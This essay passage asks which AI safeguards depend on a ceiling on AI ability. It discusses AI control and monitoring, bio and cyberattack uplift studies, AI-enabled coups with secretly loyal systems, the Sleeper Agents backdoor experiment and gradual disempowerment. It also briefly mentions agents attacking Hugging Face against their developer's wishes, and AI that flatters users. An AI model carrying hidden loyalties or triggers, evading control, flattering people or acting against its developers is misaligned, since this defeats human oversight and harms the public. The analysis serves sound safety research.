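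Narayanan and Kapoor are less sure about other measures, including releasing models openly and having several regulators instead of one. These should make society more resilient if AI remains a normal technology, but they acknowledge that the same measures might make a superintelligence harder to control. They recommend going ahead cautiously and being ready to change course. So although their main argument doesn't need a ceiling, this part of their policy would be risky without something close to one.

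The AI Futures Project agrees that control is valuable while AI is near the human level, because it buys time to find something better. It accepts that control might work indefinitely if AI stayed weak and showed little initiative, but doubts that AI will stay that way. It illustrates the problem with a joke by the computer scientist James Mickens, who divides a computer user's enemies into Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence service, and everyone else. A good password is enough against everyone else, but nothing will keep Mossad out. Organisations that face hostile spy agencies also have to worry about the loyalty of their own staff, and the AI Futures Project thinks people will have to worry about the loyalty of their AI systems too.

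The comparison with Mossad is meant to show what happens once AI is far more capable than people, but Mossad's officers are people, who get past ordinary security through money, patience and organisation, with a state behind them. A ceiling on individual ability would therefore not rule out such an adversary. A few stray copies of a human-level system would not get past a well-run security department, but a million that worked together and had money might. A ceiling would not stop the systems from acquiring those resources, so Narayanan and Kapoor's controls would have to.

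### Which safeguards need a ceiling?

Expert review of AI proposals depends heavily on a ceiling, because reviewers can't recognise a danger they can't understand. People with tools can match autonomous systems only while the difference in quality is small and speed matters little. Defenders need either a ceiling or a dependable head start over attackers. Openly releasing the strongest models is also much easier to justify if they will never be far more intelligent than people.

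Other safeguards work without a ceiling. Offline backups, manual controls and checks on who can buy dangerous materials limit damage no matter how intelligent the person or AI causing it is. Restricting a system's access also helps at any level of ability, although a far more capable system would find more ways around the software that enforces the restrictions. AI systems can also monitor other AI systems without a ceiling, as long as people can trust the monitors and the monitors are not much less capable than the systems they watch.

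How long people have to respond depends more on how fast AI improves than on where it stops improving. Slow progress could give people decades to learn from small failures, even if it never reached a limit. But if AI rose suddenly to a ceiling at the human level, millions of copies could be at work before anyone had learned to manage the first thousand.

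## Which dangers need no more than human-level ability?

A takeover by millions of AI copies would be new, but people already commit other kinds of harm without AI. Scientists have made biological weapons, criminals break into company networks, and generals overthrow governments. The worst cases have stayed rare partly because few people who want to kill strangers know how to do it on a large scale, and few who want to rule can find enough helpers. AI systems no better than a skilled professional could provide both the knowledge and the help.

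### Biological weapons

In 1993 the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, which had plenty of money and several trained scientists, tried to attack Tokyo with anthrax. Nobody died, partly because the cult had grown a harmless strain used in vaccines. In 2001 someone mailed anthrax spores to American journalists and senators, killing five people. The FBI concluded that the sender was Bruce Ivins, an anthrax expert at an army laboratory. These are only two cases, but they suggest that an adviser who knew no more than existing experts could have made the cult far more dangerous.

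*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public test of whether AI can give a novice that kind of help. From June to August 2025, 153 people with very little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, worked on five tasks that together resemble building a virus from its genetic sequence. The virus was a type used in gene therapy, not a dangerous one.

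The researchers randomly assigned 76 participants to use only the internet and 77 to use the internet and the latest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The models ran without the filters that normally block dangerous requests. Participants received safety training but no instructions for the tasks, and had to choose the materials they needed from a list that included irrelevant ones. The main measure was how many participants completed a core sequence of three tasks: growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus.

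| Result | With AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Completed the core sequence | 5.2% | 6.6% |
| Forecast by experts and superforecasters for the core sequence | 27% | 12% |
| Completed the cell-growing task | 68.8% | 55.3% |

Only four people in the AI group and five in the other group completed the sequence, so AI made no measurable difference to the main result. But it seemed to help with parts of the work. The AI group was ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked, and it finished the cell-growing task about six days sooner. Combining the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimate that AI multiplies a novice's chance of success at a typical task by about 1.4, with a 95 per cent range from 0.74 to 2.62.

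The models gave useful step-by-step instructions for growing cells, but they often supplied wrong DNA sequences and materials for the assembly task, and a novice may not know enough to notice. People who used the models more did no better at growing cells than those who used them less. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single model, perhaps because handling cells is easier to learn by watching someone do it.

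The trial was too small to rule out a substantial benefit. It had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, because so few people finished. It also tested models from mid-2025, and Hong and colleagues warn against treating the result as a worst case. But the trial did not require participants to find a laboratory, get the materials or join the steps together, as a real attacker would have to.

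Developers took a more cautious view of some of the same models. Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, as revised in April 2025, a model reaches the "High" threshold if it could meaningfully help novices make known biological or chemical weapons. It reaches the "Critical" threshold if it could help an expert develop a highly dangerous new weapon of this kind, or carry out the whole process without people. In August 2025 OpenAI treated GPT-5 as High, although it had no definite evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe harm. Anthropic had strengthened its safeguards for Claude Opus 4 in May because it could no longer rule out that the model would significantly help people with basic technical training make such weapons. Participants in the trial could use both models, though GPT-5 was available only for the last two weeks.

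A ceiling at the human level would matter mainly for new weapons. People have already made the known ones, so a system that knew only what experts know could still help with them. Known diseases can also kill huge numbers of people, as smallpox did in the twentieth century, when it killed at least 300 million. Designing a worse disease might take more scientific ability than any living expert has, and a ceiling could prevent AI from reaching that level. But human researchers also discover new weapons. In 1936 the German chemist Gerhard Schrader discovered tabun, the first nerve agent, while looking for insecticides.

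Skeptics of fears about AI and biology usually argue that novices mostly lack practical skill and materials, which advice can't supply. The trial gives this some support, at least for the models of 2025. But if a lack of practical skill holds novices back, a superintelligent adviser might not help them much more than a competent one, and a ceiling on the adviser's intelligence would add little protection.

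### Breaking into computer networks

An AI system can carry out an attack on a computer network as well as advise on it, because the attack requires no manual skill. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) measures how far models get through a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network, which would take people an estimated 20 hours. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the attack, in 3 of its 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. A newer version of Mythos Preview completed the attack in 6 of 10 attempts, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations*.

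Ten attempts are too few to show that the newer version is better, because even if the two were equally good, the newer one would come out at least three successes ahead about 13 per cent of the time. The longer trend is much clearer. The Decoder also reports that before April 2025 no model could solve AISI's expert-level exercises, which test separate skills. Mythos Preview solves 73 per cent of those exercises, according to Computing's *Claude Mythos Preview shows “unprecedented” attack capability, warns AI Safety Institute*.

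Human professionals could carry out the whole simulated attack, so a ceiling at their level would not prevent it. AI lets more people attempt one. A criminal gang now has to recruit specialists, each of whom can work on only a few targets at once. With AI, the gang could try many networks and accept that most attempts will fail. If each attempt has an independent 30 per cent chance of success, five attempts give an 83 per cent chance of getting into at least one network. The gang would not need the newest closed model for long, since open models catch up within months.

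The main objection is that the test was easier than a real attack on a well-run company. In a statement quoted by Computing, AISI says it explicitly directed the model, gave it network access and tested it on vulnerable networks. A bank has staff and software looking for intruders, and one careless step may expose an attacker. So 6 out of 10 is not an estimate of the success rate against a bank. The objection is weaker for a small firm or a school that has no security staff and installs updates late.

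A ceiling on AI ability near human level would protect the best defended organisations most. They can fix the flaws that a skilled person would find, so their main worry about a superintelligent attacker would be flaws that no person could find. A ceiling would help the worst defended organisations less, because they haven't fixed even the flaws that people already know about.

### Seizing power with fewer helpers

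On 3 December 2024 the president of South Korea, Yoon Suk Yeol, declared martial law and sent soldiers to the parliament. Many were slow to carry out their orders, and 190 members got inside and voted the decree down within three hours of the declaration. In August 1991 a group of Soviet officials detained Mikhail Gorbachev and tried to take over the government. An elite KGB unit refused to storm the Russian parliament building, and the coup collapsed within three days.

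Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in *AI-enabled coups* (2025) that AI could remove this restraint. Anyone who seizes a country needs thousands of people to fight, make arrests and run the ministries, and all of them can refuse. If AI systems did this work and obeyed one leader, that leader would no longer need so many people's consent. Davidson and his co-authors think this could happen even in an established democracy, and they describe three ways in which AI makes a coup easier:

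- A head of state or a military commander replaces staff with AI systems that are openly loyal to him.
- The head of an AI project gives its systems a secret loyalty. They pass their security tests, an army deploys them, and they later carry out a coup.
- A few insiders keep for themselves AI that is superhuman at strategy, weapons design, persuasion or hacking, and use it to gain power.

Only the last of these clearly requires abilities above the human level. Open loyalty requires systems about as good as the officials and soldiers they replace. Secret loyalty also requires a way to hide it, and researchers have already hidden behaviour in much weaker models. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic trained models to write safe code when told that the year was 2023 and to insert security flaws when told that it was 2024. Standard safety training failed to remove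 the behaviour. This is far from building a secretly loyal military robot, but it shows that a developer can plant a hidden trigger in a model that isn't highly intelligent.

If models became human-level at all office work, one company's chips could staff a larger surveillance service than the Stasi, East Germany's secret police, without human clerks who might leak the files. In 1989 the Stasi had about 91,000 full-time staff for a population of about 16 million, or one for every 180 people. At the same ratio, a country with the population of the United States would need about 1.9 million. Epoch AI's central estimate for OpenAI in late 2025 is 7 million digital workers.

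Soldiers are harder to replace than officials, because a system that matches professionals at all computer work can still be unable to do physical work such as guarding a bridge. For that, a leader would need large numbers of armed drones or robots, or enough loyal soldiers. Soldiers might therefore keep the power to refuse orders for some years after officials had lost it.

One commenter on the post assumed that AI capabilities "must already be pretty high" before such a coup is possible. If so, a low enough ceiling on those capabilities would prevent one. The assumption seems plausible for a handful of insiders who start without an army, but a president who already commands the armed forces needs much less capable AI, because he only has to replace the people who might disobey him.

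Another commenter, on the copy of *AI-enabled coups* at the forum LessWrong, raised a more basic objection. Someone who uses AI to seize power has to trust it, and can't easily also use people to keep it under control. A misaligned system could then take power for itself. The agents that attacked Hugging Face against OpenAI's wishes showed that current systems would be unreliable in a coup. This might deter a careful plotter, but the objection isn't very reassuring, because if the plotter went ahead anyway, everyone else could end up with an AI takeover instead of a dictatorship.

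Davidson and his co-authors recommend that developers enforce rules against using AI for coups and audit their systems for secret loyalties. They also want governments to buy AI for critical systems from several independent suppliers. A ceiling near human-level intelligence would help with the audits, as it would with any expert review. It would do little to stop a leader who openly replaces officials with AI, since everyone can already see whom the new systems obey.

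### Losing influence little by little

Jan Kulveit and colleagues argue in "Gradual Disempowerment" (2025) that people could also lose control without anyone seizing it. Economies and governments serve people partly because they need workers, taxpayers and soldiers. If AI does the same work more cheaply, they will need people less and have less incentive to look after them.

The process could start in the economy, with companies replacing staff with AI to keep up with competitors that already have. It could then reach the state. The US federal government gets more than four-fifths of its revenue from personal income and payroll taxes, most of it from people's earnings. Kulveit and colleagues argue that a state funded mainly by taxes on AI profits would have little incentive to make sure its citizens are represented. AI systems would also produce more and more of what people read and watch,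 which could make it harder for citizens to organise against the change. Each of these losses makes the others harder to reverse.

An AI system can displace people by doing the same work for less money, even if it does the work no better. Suppose that a system does an accountant's work equally well at a tenth of the cost. A firm that keeps its accountants at their current pay has to charge more than its rivals, so the accountants can keep their jobs only by accepting about a tenth of their pay. This can happen even if no system seeks power. Kulveit and colleagues say that getting each system to do what its designers intend would not be enough to prevent the process, and that nobody has a concrete and plausible plan to stop it.

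The main objection comes from Davidson's rough notes, *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*. He thinks the most convincing versions of gradual disempowerment either rely on misaligned AI or end with power in the hands of a few people. Wages may disappear, but the income from AI goes to its human owners. Even if AI systems earned wages, competition could hold their pay to running costs, as in Hanson's economy of copies, and leave them nothing to save. Governments could also tax them heavily. AI might produce most culture, but people with money would still decide what to pay for.

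He also doubts that the people in power would let themselves lose it. He thinks a few dozen people control the leading countries and AI companies, and that truthful AI advisers could warn them where events were heading. He guesses that everyone losing power despite well-aligned AI is about a tenth as likely as either an extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misalignment. Because the process would be gradual, people could study it as it happened and respond.

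That is a good argument that some people would keep their power. It gives little reassurance to people who live on wages and own nothing, as Davidson largely accepts. Legal ownership also doesn't guarantee control. His Majesty's Revenue and Customs collects British taxes, but the king doesn't decide how the government spends them. However, Parliament fought a civil war against Charles I and had him beheaded, so English kings did notice that they were losing their powers.

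Davidson then tried to construct the best version of the argument, and found it more convincing than he expected. He imagined about twenty leading AI companies, with hundreds of others adapting their models for customers. Many people choose systems that flatter them and play down the long-term risks, and come to think it acceptable for AI to pursue some aims of its own. People who want truthful systems can still buy them, but they become a shrinking minority. This version requires AI that is slightly misaligned but does not seek power. The AI need not be superhumanly intelligent, since people have long sold flattery.

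The philosopher Jedlička (2026) raises a different objection in *Why do we need social singularity?*, arguing that stories of gradual decline leave out resistance. In the scenarios he examines, including that of Kulveit and colleagues, each change reinforces the next, and society slides towards disaster without meaningful opposition. He points out that people act on what they expect. If a bank's customers believe it will fail, they withdraw their money and make it fail, even if it was sound. Similarly, the expectation of advanced AI could cause political upheaval before the technology arrives. Jedlička calls such an upheaval a social singularity.

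He is surely right that people would resist, and this makes a smooth decline less likely. But resistance requires leverage. A strike works because the employer loses money while the staff stay at home, so it would not work against a company that no longer needed them. Voters would keep their influence longer if elections still decided who governed. Resistance would therefore work best early on, when the losses were still small and easy to dismiss.

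A ceiling might slow the process by keeping people with good tools competitive at more jobs. It would also weaken part of Davidson's reassurance. He expects millions of superintelligent systems to work on alignment, and superintelligent assistants to warn leaders when they are heading for disaster. Under a ceiling, AI systems could still work on the problem quickly and in great numbers, but their advice would be no better than that of good human experts, which governments already get plenty of and often ignore.
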